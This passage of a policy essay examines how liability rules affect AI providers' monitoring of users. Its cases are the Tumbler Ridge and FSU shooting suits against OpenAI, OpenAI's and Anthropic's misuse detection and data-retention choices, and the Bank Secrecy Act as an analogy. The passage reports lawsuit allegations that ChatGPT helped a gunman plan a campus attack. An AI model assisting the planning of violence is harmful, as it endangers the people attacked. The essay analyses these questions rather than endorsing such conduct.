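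"Failure to warn" in these cases can mean not telling the police or a potential victim about a dangerous person, which is essentially the negligence claim again. It can also mean, under product law, not telling people about a danger in the product itself. What a provider has learned can count against it under the product claim too. In a separate lawsuit over a murder-suicide, Judge Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to pause the federal case while state cases went ahead. According to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, he noted that theories such as failure to warn depend on the specific risks a defendant knew about, and that those risks may differ between self-harm and harm to others. A provider that keeps finding users who discuss violence learns about that risk from its own monitoring, even if it never identifies any of them. Product law usually also covers risks that a company should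 have known about, so never looking would be only a partial defense.

Under *Taamneh*, a defendant is liable for aiding and abetting only if it knows about the wrong while it is helping. On OpenAI's version of events, it had no such knowledge. It closed the flagged account in June, and nobody at the company recognized the user when they later used ChatGPT through another account. The ban therefore helped OpenAI legally, whether or not it made the public safer. This defense would be much weaker if the records showed that an employee had noticed the other account before February.

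### OpenAI's request to move the cases to Canada

In its September motions, OpenAI argued that courts in British Columbia should hear the Tumbler Ridge cases. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reports that the company pointed to witnesses and records in the province and said evidence would be easier to compel there. It also said that British Columbia's interest in understanding the tragedy "far outweighs" California's general interest in regulating companies based in the state. American judges can dismiss a case on such grounds if a foreign court is clearly more suitable.

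British Columbia complicated the argument a few days later by filing its own suit in California. It is awkward for OpenAI to rely on the interests of a government that would rather litigate there. But a judge does not have to defer to the province's preference, and the province may have chosen California because it expects to win more money there.

OpenAI also argued that the shooting involves local policing, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. This suggests that it might also argue that other institutions had opportunities to prevent the attack and that a call from OpenAI might have changed nothing. Tarasoff's killer stayed free even after his therapists told the police about him. The plaintiffs will have to show that a report in June 2025 would probably have led someone to take action that prevented the attack the following February.

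The location of the trial also affects the incentive to monitor, because it affects how much a provider pays if it loses. British Columbia's wrongful-death law generally compensates relatives for financial losses but not for grief, so the death of a child can produce a very small award. Canadian courts also cap damages for pain and suffering. California juries can award parents large sums for the loss of a child's companionship. If the cases move, whatever effect liability has on monitoring will probably shrink, for better and worse: OpenAI would pay less for having flagged the account, and would also have less reason to report the next one. (A California judge could instead keep the cases and apply British Columbian law to some of the issues.)

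### Florida State: "could not have known"

The FSU gunman killed two people and injured several others. The widow of one victim says ChatGPT helped him plan the attack (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Reese Gourley, a Pennsylvania woman injured in the shooting, filed a federal suit (DeBois, 2026, *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime*). She filed it in August 2026 against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

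Florida is pursuing both civil and criminal action against OpenAI. In September 2026, the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a judge to stop the company from developing new AI models until it adopted additional safety measures, according to Kveglis (2026), *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*.

OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the victims' suits. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argues it could not have known about the gunman's plans and did not owe anyone a warning that might have stopped him. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that, in a filing covering three suits, OpenAI also argues that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information, and that ChatGPT is neither a product nor defective.

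The claim that OpenAI could not have known about the FSU gunman is stronger than the claim that it did not know. OpenAI's computers processed every message he sent, and two months after the FSU attack its software was able to flag Van Rootselaar, so the FSU plaintiffs can ask why the software missed him. There may be a good answer. Hunters and crime novelists ask ordinary questions about guns, and OpenAI's emphasis on factual information suggests that it sees the FSU gunman's questions the same way. But that answer would depend on what his messages said, and a court might need to see them before accepting it.

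This defense also gets harder to use as detection improves. A company with a crude keyword filter can plausibly say that it had no way to spot a careful killer, but that is harder to say for a company that advertises software able to recognize subtle warning signs across many conversations. A better detector can therefore increase a provider's risk of liability even for users the detector misses, at least where liability depends on what the provider should have known. Courts could limit this effect by comparing each provider with the rest of the industry instead of with its own best detection tools.

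The argument about products matters because strict product liability does not depend on what OpenAI knew. Courts have generally refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher of a mushroom guide after two readers relied on it and needed liver transplants. But in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims against Character.AI proceed insofar as they concerned the design of its app and not the ideas in its output. That decision does not bind the judge in the FSU cases. If he follows it, the plaintiffs can pursue a claim that depends little on whether anyone at OpenAI had read the gunman's chats.

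The defense based on factual information has an exception that depends on the defendant's state of mind. In 1997 a federal appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help murderers. OpenAI has made no such concession, and a general-purpose chatbot is very different from a murder manual. The widow responds that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct.

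### Did the flag hurt OpenAI, or the silence after it?

OpenAI flagged nothing in Florida, but the victims still sued, and the state's attorney general asked for a far more drastic remedy than damages. Monitoring does seem to have weakened OpenAI's position in the Tumbler Ridge cases. It cannot argue there, as it can in Florida, that it knew nothing, and Altman has apologized for exactly the failure that the plaintiffs allege. The Tumbler Ridge cases are also more numerous, with 37 claims and a provincial government among the plaintiffs, but one would expect more lawsuits there in any case because the attack killed four times as many people, most of them children.

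The plaintiffs object that OpenAI looked at the flagged activity and then did not tell the police. If it had called them in June 2025 and the attack had still happened, the victims could have complained about the chatbot's answers, but the main negligence claim would have largely disappeared.

That does not make detection legally harmless, because a provider deciding whether to monitor cannot know that it will report the right people. Let *a* be the chance that it loses a lawsuit over an attacker it never flagged, *b* the chance if it flagged the attacker but made no report, and *c* the chance if it did report. If monitoring flags a share *d* of future attackers and the provider reports a share *r* of those, its chance of losing a suit over an attack is *a* without monitoring. With monitoring, it is

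(1 − d)·a + d·[(1 − r)·b + r·c].

Monitoring reduces this chance only if (1 − r)·b + r·c is less than *a*. The condition doesn't include *d*, the share of attackers detected, which affects only the size of the effect. Whether monitoring helps or hurts the provider in court depends on what share of the flagged attackers it reports. If a report always protects the provider, so that *c* is zero, the provider must report more than 1 − a/b of flagged attackers for monitoring to help.

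If *a* is 10% and *b* is 40%, both invented figures, the provider must report at least three-quarters of the attackers it flags to be no worse off for monitoring. If courts came to expect monitoring and *a* rose to 20%, reporting half would be enough. If courts treated providers that never monitored as harshly as those that monitored and stayed silent, even a provider that reported nobody would be no worse off for monitoring. The formula leaves out attacks that a report or a ban prevents, which lead to no lawsuit. Counting them would lower the share the provider must report, perhaps by a lot.

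A provider can raise *r* only by reporting more people, because it cannot tell which flagged users will attack. Most flagged users would be harmless, as in the previous section's example, so a company determined to report three-quarters of the real attackers would also report many people who were writing thrillers or venting about a boss, and police would visit some of them. The provider bears almost none of that harm, so liability for failing to report, like a fine for it, could lead to far too many reports.

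### How OpenAI changed its rules on calling the police

OpenAI has moved toward reporting more. It used to look for signs of an attack's target, means and timing. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing any of these with ChatGPT. She also wrote that mental-health and behavioral experts help assess difficult cases. She said that under these criteria OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

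OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes the process:

1. Automated systems flag an account or conversation.
2. Trained reviewers read it in context, including surrounding conversations and the user's behavior over time. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or escalate the case.
3. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk.
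4. OpenAI notifies the police if the conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others.

The standard in the last step is almost the same as the old one. According to Edelson, the earlier policy also required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm. The main change is in what evidence counts toward it. The word "imminent" is still a problem in a case like Van Rootselaar's. The attack came eight months after the flag in June, so any risk she posed then was not imminent in the usual sense. OpenAI says it would now report her, which implies that it reads the word loosely.

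The narrow wording may have a legal reason. The US Stored Communications Act restricts when certain services can hand over the contents of users' communications, with an exception for emergencies that involve a danger of death or serious injury. A provider that believed the act covered its chats would have reason to limit its voluntary reports to emergencies. OpenAI invoked the act when it tried to keep the Tumbler Ridge logs sealed, but Corley found that it had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. If other judges agree, providers will be freer to report users and less able to cite the act as a reason for not reporting them.

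The date of the change is unclear. O'Leary wrote on February 26 that OpenAI had refined the criteria "several months ago", and Global News asked the company exactly when. Her wording suggests that the change came before the February 10 attack, in which case the lawsuits did not cause it.

The timing could also matter in court. Under the federal rules of evidence, plaintiffs generally cannot prove negligence by pointing to precautions a defendant took after the injury, because otherwise companies would hesitate to make improvements. The rule does not cover earlier changes, so if OpenAI loosened its criteria in the fall of 2025, the plaintiffs may be able to use the change, and they can ask why nobody applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned. A company that improves its rules therefore takes on some risk from its old decisions. It can reduce this risk by reviewing those decisions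 again, but that costs money and may turn up more people it should have reported.

### Canada's response

Solomon soon asked for such a review. Bloomberg Law's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that he and other Canadian ministers had met OpenAI's leaders on February 24, and that he said afterwards they were disappointed to hear of no substantial new safety measures. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, reported that the federal government reconvened an expert panel on online harms and threatened legislation unless the company made changes. Two days after the meeting, O'Leary's letter promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds at which the software flags violence.

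*Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March Solomon told Altman he wanted OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). Altman agreed to a retrospective review and to report threats directly to the RCMP. The request covered only messages OpenAI had flagged, so a company with no detection system would have had nothing to review. Regulators who demand more from companies that already monitor can therefore discourage monitoring, as a knowledge-based liability rule can. However, Solomon's request followed an exceptional failure, and other companies may not see it as a precedent.

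On the day of the February meeting, Owen and Hayes, who run a media and technology center at McGill University, proposed a broader approach. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (2026), they urged ministers to cover chatbots in a new version of an online-safety bill that had lapsed in 2025. The old bill would have required large social media services to assess and reduce the risks of harmful content. A duty of that kind applies whether or not a provider has flagged a particular account, so a provider could not avoid it by choosing not to monitor.

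Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, would first require companies to publish their standards for escalating a case beyond a ban, along with annual totals of their disclosures to the police. If those standards were too strict, the government could develop uniform ones. Geist is concerned with balancing safety and privacy, but his proposal also bears on the incentive to monitor. A provider that had referred nobody to the police would have to publish that figure and might face questions about it, whereas a purely knowledge-based rule would not require this disclosure. Published totals can mislead, however, since none of Amazon's million reports of suspected child abuse images gave the police enough to act on.

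The argument that liability discourages monitoring fits OpenAI's position in the Tumbler Ridge cases well. The company could adapt Judge Wilkinson's reasoning about AOL and argue that providers will flag fewer users if a flag can become the basis of 37 claims. The plaintiffs could reply that they want OpenAI to act on its flags, and that a provider can protect itself by reporting the users it flags. The formula above partly supports both arguments, because reporting protects the provider, but only for the attackers it chooses to report.

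OpenAI's behavior after the attack somewhat supports the plaintiffs' side. Even though lawsuits were an obvious possibility, it promised the Canadian government more detection and more reports to the police. But it was also under heavy political pressure, and could hardly have cut back its monitoring two weeks after a school shooting. A smaller provider that nobody is watching might respond to the same lawsuits by not building a review team, and the public would have no easy way to find out.

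## What AI developers monitor, and what they choose not to see

OpenAI and Anthropic both scan conversations automatically, have staff investigate suspicious accounts, and publish reports about some of the people they catch. If knowledge-based liability strongly discouraged monitoring, AI developers would instead keep few records of what their users do and employ few people to read them. In 2026, however, both companies designed systems for business customers in which their own employees see little or none of the text. They say they did this to protect customers' privacy.

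### How OpenAI and Anthropic look for misuse

OpenAI scans conversations with classifiers, models trained to sort text or images into categories such as threatening and harmless. It also uses reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching. Staff then review flagged accounts, as described in the previous section. When they ban someone, they may also ban that person's other accounts. OpenAI also acts on reports from users and outsiders, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*.

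OpenAI's API lets other companies' software send requests to its models. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of these requests, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days to look for abuse.

Anthropic reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half (*System Trust and Reporting*, January 2026), and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (*System Trust and Reporting*, July 2026).

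These totals are a poor measure of how much misuse Anthropic finds. They include people who broke its terms of service or used Claude from a country it does not serve, and Anthropic can often detect a user's country without reading what they typed. Someone who opens a hundred fake accounts counts a hundred times. Anthropic does not break the totals down by reason, so the eightfold increase in early 2026 could come mostly from fake accounts or from a stricter policy on regions.

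Users appealed 398,000 bans in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 of them, or about one in ten. A rule that pushed providers to monitor harder would probably lead to more mistaken bans.

### The cases they publish

OpenAI has published reports on misuse of its models since early 2024. The June 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* covers ten cases, including deceptive job offers, online propaganda and a scam that apparently operated from Cambodia. In June 2026 OpenAI described two groups of accounts, probably from China, that it had banned for trying to manipulate American debates about technology. One group wrote social media posts blaming AI data centers for higher electricity bills, according to *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published that October, describes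 two more propaganda operations, one Russian and one Iranian. Google's threat researchers published a similar report in January 2025 about state-backed groups that had tried to use Gemini models.

Investigators sometimes follow a case well beyond the first suspicious account. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a supposed Israeli think tank, whose website was full of copied academic work and included an index that rated Russia's "sovereignty" favorably. A company that wanted to know as little as possible about its users would have banned the first accounts without investigating further.

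In these reports, OpenAI publicly admits specific knowledge of misuse, but the legal risk is smaller than it might seem. Propaganda rarely has an individual victim who could sue OpenAI, and OpenAI has usually closed the accounts by the time a report appears, which helps it under *Taamneh*. Fraud is riskier to write about because it has victims who lost money. OpenAI published scam cases anyway, but it chose which ones, and it has little reason to pick one where its staff saw a fraud and let it continue.

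OpenAI says it does this work because its mission requires it to stop authoritarian governments from using AI to coerce critics or interfere in democracies, and because each operation it disrupts helps it improve its defenses. Some monitoring also protects its business directly. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which a competitor could use to train its own models. Hamdani's theory predicts this sort of monitoring under any liability rule. It less easily explains the propaganda investigations, unless OpenAI expects a scandal to drive away customers or bring regulation.

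### A pause to improve the filters

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse (Amodei, 2026). The pause delayed some launches. Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

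Anthropic's pause to wait for a better detector is good evidence that it will give up revenue to prevent misuse, and somewhat weaker evidence that it wants to know more about individual users. Waiting would be odd if knowledge of misuse were mainly a legal burden, especially since Anthropic had seen in the lyrics lawsuit how plaintiffs could use its filters as evidence against it. But a misuse classifier can block a request as well as record it, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists blocking safeguards and monitoring separately. Blocking prevents harm, which benefits a developer under any liability rule, so Anthropic could have wanted a better detector for that reason alone.

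In the same essay, Amodei supported holding AI companies responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026) endorses this position in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei may well be sincere, but such a rule would also cost Anthropic less than it would cost competitors that do less monitoring.

### Thirty days of business conversations

Anthropic's rules on keeping business customers' data offer a better test, because they concern information and not just blocking. Before June 2026, some businesses could use all of Anthropic's models with zero data retention, which meant the company did not store their prompts or Claude's answers. On June 9 it ended that option for its new Mythos-class models and required businesses using them to let it keep their conversations for 30 days. These models were Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners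 could use, and Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with extra safeguards.

According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the reason was that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Its examples include state-sponsored espionage and campaigns to steal data and hold it to ransom.

Counting suspicious requests by account can make criminals much easier to identify, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose one account in 2,000 belongs to a criminal, and a classifier flags 5% of criminals' requests and 1% of everyone else's. The chance that any one flagged request came from a criminal is then about 1 in 400, which is too low to justify acting on it. But if the provider can examine 1,000 requests from each account, an honest customer will have about 10 flagged requests and a criminal about 50. If the provider investigates every account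 with 30 or more, it will catch over 99% of the criminals and investigate almost no honest customers.

A security firm testing its own systems might set off hundreds of alerts, and someone has to read the requests to tell the firm from a criminal. This is an argument for keeping the text of requests for a while, as well as the number of alerts.

Anthropic employees could open a retained conversation only if the system had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they opened one. In a lawsuit, that log could show when an employee learned of a fraud, or that nobody had opened the conversation. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days, with exceptions for safety investigations and for data the law requires it to keep. A fraud victim may not discover the loss until the evidence is gone.

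By June the first Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs had sued OpenAI over an account it had flagged. Anthropic could see that finding a dangerous user might lead to a lawsuit, and it still chose to collect more information, against the wishes of some of its best customers. This is the clearest evidence from either company against the strong version of the worry that knowledge-based liability rules discourage monitoring. It is less informative about violent individuals, because the policy applied to businesses and mainly targeted cyberattacks and similar threats.

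### Why businesses wanted less monitoring

On August 19, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero data retention for its most advanced models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this policy with Anthropic's data retention requirement. Anthropic dropped the requirement on September 1, less than three months after it took effect, following what CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* calls pushback from enterprise customers.

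Anthropic's replacement is called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's software looks for patterns of serious misuse and alerts the customer's staff. One bank wrote in an endorsement, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company consulted more than 100 customers, including large banks. Some worked under rules about who may see privileged legal material or reports on drug safety. Others would have had to notify their own customers and rewrite contracts before another company could hold their data.

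Until the system was ready, eligible businesses could use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic still checked their requests with real-time classifiers and could withdraw the arrangement in response to misuse, according to its *Covered Models*. Bonifacic (2026) reported on November 23, in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

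OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, also looks for patterns across related requests. The text stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, where only the customer has the keys to decrypt it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company learns an alert's category and severity but not what the user wrote.

| Arrangement | What the developer's software can check | What the developer's employees can learn |
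|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business use | Requests one at a time and, for about 30 days, together | The text of flagged conversations |
| OpenAI's earlier zero-retention system | Each request on its own | A limited safety signal, plus images flagged as possible child abuse |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Related requests together | The category and severity of an alert |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with automated review only | Related requests together | None of the text has to reach them, because the customer reviews the alerts |
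| Downloaded weights | Nothing | Nothing, unless an outsider reports misuse |

OpenAI scans zero-retention customers' images for child abuse material, although it could have avoided its federal reporting duty for these customers by not scanning. It makes an exception to its promise not to keep their data, retaining flagged images so that employees can check them and file reports. At least for this kind of material, a duty triggered by knowledge did not lead OpenAI to stop looking. Few companies would want to be known for failing to look for child abuse images, so OpenAI may treat other kinds of misuse differently.

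### What a severity score tells a provider

Whatever the motive, these systems reduce what a provider's employees know. Suppose an insurance company employee uses the company's Anthropic account to write letters defrauding pensioners. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the alert would go to the insurer, which could read the letters and dismiss the employee. The insurer would then know about the fraud and bear any liability that came with knowing. Anthropic might never learn of it, so the pensioners would have little chance of showing that Anthropic knew.

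This works well when an honest customer has a dishonest employee, or when someone is using the customer's stolen login. It would work badly if the customer's owners ran the fraud, since they would receive the alerts. Both developers reduce that risk by offering these arrangements only to eligible customers. But Anthropic says some products built on Claude may extend zero data retention to their own business customers, which puts another company between Anthropic and the user.

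A plaintiff might call these designs willful blindness, as Judge Posner called Aimster's encryption. But Aimster showed no benefit from its encryption, while OpenAI and Anthropic can show that hiding the text helps banks and hospitals meet their legal duties of confidentiality. Both companies also kept their detectors running, which is hard to reconcile with an intent to avoid discovering misuse.

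OpenAI's position is more awkward once its software reports severe misuse on an account. If nobody at the company can read the text, OpenAI may strongly suspect a crime without being able to confirm it. Leaving the account open would be risky, since a court might say OpenAI had chosen a system that kept it from learning more. Closing it would be safer legally but might cut off an innocent customer. Customers who appeal can share the relevant text, which can sometimes settle the question. A customer with something to hide would presumably refuse, so a refusal would be some evidence of misuse.

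### Phones and published weights

A developer sees even less when a model runs on the user's own device. Apple's AI features, introduced in 2024, handle simpler requests on the device and send harder ones to servers designed so that Apple's staff cannot read them. Apple's stated reason is privacy, as it was when it dropped its plan to scan iCloud photos. The design also leaves Apple with no conversations to review. Few people would expect Apple to review users' requests, because most of these features summarize messages or tidy up prose.

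When a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't see how people use the model. Some companies accept this for one model while closely monitoring the use of another. OpenAI, which reviews suspicious ChatGPT accounts, published the weights of two models in August 2025. Before the release, its researchers retrained a model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, because OpenAI would not be able to watch how people used the published models. The test was meant to show what a malicious user might achieve, though such tests cannot identify who is misusing a model.

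Mark Zuckerberg said in 2024 that Meta published its Llama models because it didn't want to depend on a competitor's closed platform and didn't make its money by selling access to models. The second reason fits Hamdani's theory, since a company that sells advertising loses little revenue when it cannot see who is running its model. Neither reason involves avoiding knowledge of misuse.

### Would they look harder under another rule?

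OpenAI and Anthropic monitor for misuse, which refutes the claim that developers will not monitor under knowledge-based rules. Their practices do not show how much more they would do under a different rule. As in the first section's worked example, a provider with commercial reasons to monitor may still have a legal reason not to improve its detector. An outsider would see an active safety team whether or not the provider improved the detector.

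Trends over time are weak evidence because too much else changed. Anthropic's bans increased while it gained users and released more powerful models. A better comparison would use a change in the law that affected only one kind of misuse. In March 2026, *Cox* made it much less risky for providers to discover copyright infringement, but left their legal risk from discovering fraud and violence roughly unchanged. If fear of liability had been discouraging monitoring, providers should then have increased their monitoring for infringement more than for other misuse. Outsiders cannot check this because neither company's published totals separate copyright from other violations.

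The evidence also comes from two large companies that governments and journalists watch closely. Smaller developers and companies that run models with published weights as a service may monitor far less. They also have less reason to publish figures.

In the announcements described here, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives liability as a reason for limiting what it can see. That is some evidence against a liability motive, because customers' privacy and legal duties explain the zero-retention systems well, and the banks that asked for them clearly had those concerns. But companies write such announcements for customers and regulators, and one that had limited its monitoring on a lawyer's advice would be unlikely to say so there. Lawsuits revealed Sean Parker's plan to stay ignorant of Napster users' names and Chad Hurley's message about YouTube's flagging link. The Tumbler Ridge cases could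 bring out similar records from OpenAI if they reach the stage where each side must hand over internal documents.

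## Rules that require or protect looking: banks, children's ages and European platforms

OpenAI and Anthropic monitor their users largely by choice, but federal law requires American banks to watch for suspicious transactions and protects them from lawsuits over what they report. US law on children's data and the European Union's rules for online platforms leave most companies free not to look, but reduce the legal risk for those that do.

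### How the Bank Secrecy Act makes ignorance expensive

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 to combat money laundering. In 1992, Congress let the Treasury set minimum standards for banks' monitoring programs, and in 2001 it made the programs mandatory. FinCEN (2026), the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, recounts this history in a proposal to reform the programs. Casinos, stockbrokers, insurers and several other kinds of financial company must also run them.

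Section 5318 of the U.S. Code's *Title 31* combines four provisions:

- A bank must have a monitoring program, with internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and independent audits.
- The Treasury can require the bank to report suspicious transactions.
- The bank may not tell the customer about a report.
- Nobody except the government can sue the bank for making a report, or for keeping it from the customer.

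Treasury rules generally require a bank to file a report when it has reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves a crime. Constructive knowledge is therefore enough, so a bank cannot excuse a failure to report by showing that nobody noticed obvious signs.

The required program matters more than the reporting duty because it makes failing to monitor costly. In the first section's worked example, a provider under a knowledge rule paid nothing if it did not monitor and $1.7 million if it did. Suppose a regulator fined providers that had no monitoring program and caught one in ten of them. Monitoring would be cheaper on average than not monitoring if the fine exceeded $17 million. If the law also excused providers that took reasonable steps after an alert, monitoring would cost $1.1 million, and the fine would only need to exceed $11 million.

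Actual fines can be much larger. In October 2024 TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion and pleaded guilty to crimes that included conspiring to fail to maintain an adequate program. The bank had a monitoring system, but for about six years it excluded types of transaction that made up 92% of the bank's volume, worth about $18 trillion. Under a pure knowledge rule, that gap would have helped TD avoid liability. FinCEN itself imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in the year to September 2025, nearly all on TD, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

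Such penalties don't always deter further violations. In August 2026, FinCEN fined UBS's American brokerage $125 million for willful violations, its second action against the firm, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's newsletter, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

Congress acknowledged in the statute that banks spend their own money on these programs partly for the public's benefit. This fits Hamdani's theory about the cost of ignorance, because a launderer who pays his fees is a profitable customer and a bank loses little by not knowing where his money came from.

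### What the shield leaves out

In 1997, after Banco Popular reported its customer Palmer Stoutt to the authorities, he and two of his companies sued the bank for defamation, malicious prosecution and unlawful arrest. The trial court ruled for the bank because the statute protects reports of possible crimes, according to FindLaw's *Stoutt v. Banco Popular de Puerto Rico*, and the appeals court affirmed in 2003. Other courts have protected only banks that reported in good faith, as Willkie's *Safe Harbor Provision*, a law firm's guide, points out. Under that reading, a bank could be liable for a report it made up to hurt a customer.

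The statute protects a bank from lawsuits over the report itself, but not from a claim by a swindler's victims that the bank kept serving him after its staff had become suspicious. The victims would have trouble proving that claim because banks generally may not hand over suspicious activity reports, even in a lawsuit, though the victims can get the underlying transaction records. Banks therefore still face some of the risk that critics of knowledge-based rules describe, but they look for suspicious activity anyway because the government can punish them if they don't.

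Lawmakers who copied this design for AI providers would have to decide whether a report also protected the provider from victims' legal claims. Their decision would matter a great deal in a case like Tumbler Ridge, where the plaintiffs' main complaint is that OpenAI did not report.

The fines go to the government, so a pensioner who lost her savings gets nothing from them. She may get some of her money back if a report arrives quickly. FinCEN runs a program that traces stolen money sent abroad. In the 2025 fiscal year, it received reports of $362.6 million in victims' losses. Its partners froze half of that money and returned $95.5 million.

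### Do banks report too much?

Financial companies filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million in 2022. Ten companies filed about 45% of the 2024 total, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025). John Hurley, the Treasury under secretary responsible for financial intelligence, complained in September 2025 that the system often overwhelms the police with reports they cannot use (Orrick's *Treasury's Hurley favors a less burdensome, outcome-based compliance process* (2025)).

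Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, offers an explanation. Banks face fines if they fail to report money laundering, and very large fines lead them to report transactions that are only slightly suspicious. In a simplified version of the argument, suppose a bank thinks a transaction has a probability *p* of being criminal. A report costs *c*, and the fine for missing a crime is *F*. The bank saves money by reporting whenever

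p·F > c, or p > c/F.

If a report costs $100 and the fine for not reporting a criminal transaction is $100,000, the bank reports anything with more than a 0.1% chance of being criminal. If the fine rises to $10 million, it reports anything above 0.001%. The police then receive many more reports, but each is a weaker sign of crime. Reporting every transaction would help them no more than reporting none, because they would still have to work out which transactions mattered.

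Takáts proposes lower fines and a fee for each report, which would raise *c*. But the legal shield keeps *c* low by preventing customers from suing over mistaken reports, which probably encourages over-reporting. Amazon's million false alarms about child abuse images came from a similar imbalance between the penalties for failing to report and for reporting by mistake.

Evidence from Italy suggests that pressure on banks doesn't have to make their reports worse. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) compared changes in reporting at banks that had on-site inspections with changes at other banks over the same period. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

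This result is useful but has two limitations. The comparison assumes that inspected banks would otherwise have changed in the same way as the others, which may be wrong if inspectors chose banks that were already about to improve. Inspections also differ from huge fines, because an inspector can show a bank how its monitoring falls short, whereas the fear of a fine for one missed crime mainly encourages the bank to report more. The Italian study is therefore stronger evidence for inspecting monitoring programs than against Takáts.

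### Are the reports useful?

Police and tax investigators do use the reports. In fiscal year 2025, 11.7% of the investigations that the Internal Revenue Service's criminal division opened began with a Bank Secrecy Act filing, usually a suspicious activity report. FinCEN also reports that 88.6% of the division's new cases had a filing connected to the main suspect. The lower figure is better evidence of use because banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000, so many people who handle cash have filings in their names before anyone suspects them.

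The FBI linked filings to 38.8% of its active investigations of complex financial crime and 15.1% of its active investigations of international terrorism. In a survey of about 1,400 people who search the database, 90% said the data helped them identify new leads. But FinCEN warns that a low response rate may make the survey less useful, and people who don't find the database useful were probably less likely to respond.

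These figures don't show what share of the 4.8 million reports helped anyone. According to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), a study by Congress's audit office, law enforcement agencies usually don't keep track, so FinCEN can't tell banks which reports were useful. The evidence shows that some reports start valuable investigations, but not that the police are better off with 4.8 million reports than with half as many.

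The cash reports are easier to criticize. Banks and other companies filed 21.5 million cash reports in fiscal year 2025, and GAO found that law enforcement agencies looked at only a small percentage. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. An adjusted threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023 and would have eliminated at least 90% of the reports each year since 2014.

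### Customers whom banks would rather not serve

A bank can also reduce its risk by closing accounts. In 2015 Merchants Bank of California closed the accounts of companies that Somali Americans used to send money to their relatives, many of whom depended on it. Somalia had almost no ordinary banks. A bank earns little from such customers and may face a large penalty if one of them turns out to be financing terrorism, so a monitoring duty can encourage it to drop them all instead of finding out which are dangerous.

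Congress has recognized this problem in the statute, which lists serving people who lack access to banks as a key policy goal that regulators must take into account. In September 2026 five agencies told banks that they may tell customers that they closed or restricted an account because of suspected fraud, and may ask where money came from, as long as they do not reveal that a report exists. The statement did not change the law, but some banks had apparently been telling customers less than the secrecy rule allowed.

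Regulators are also trying to reduce over-reporting. In October 2025 the NCUA (2025), which regulates credit unions, published joint guidance that banks do not have to document a decision not to file a report. This addresses a problem with monitoring discussed earlier, that each dismissed alert leaves a record someone can later use against the company. But it also gives auditors less evidence for judging whether staff dismissed the right alerts.

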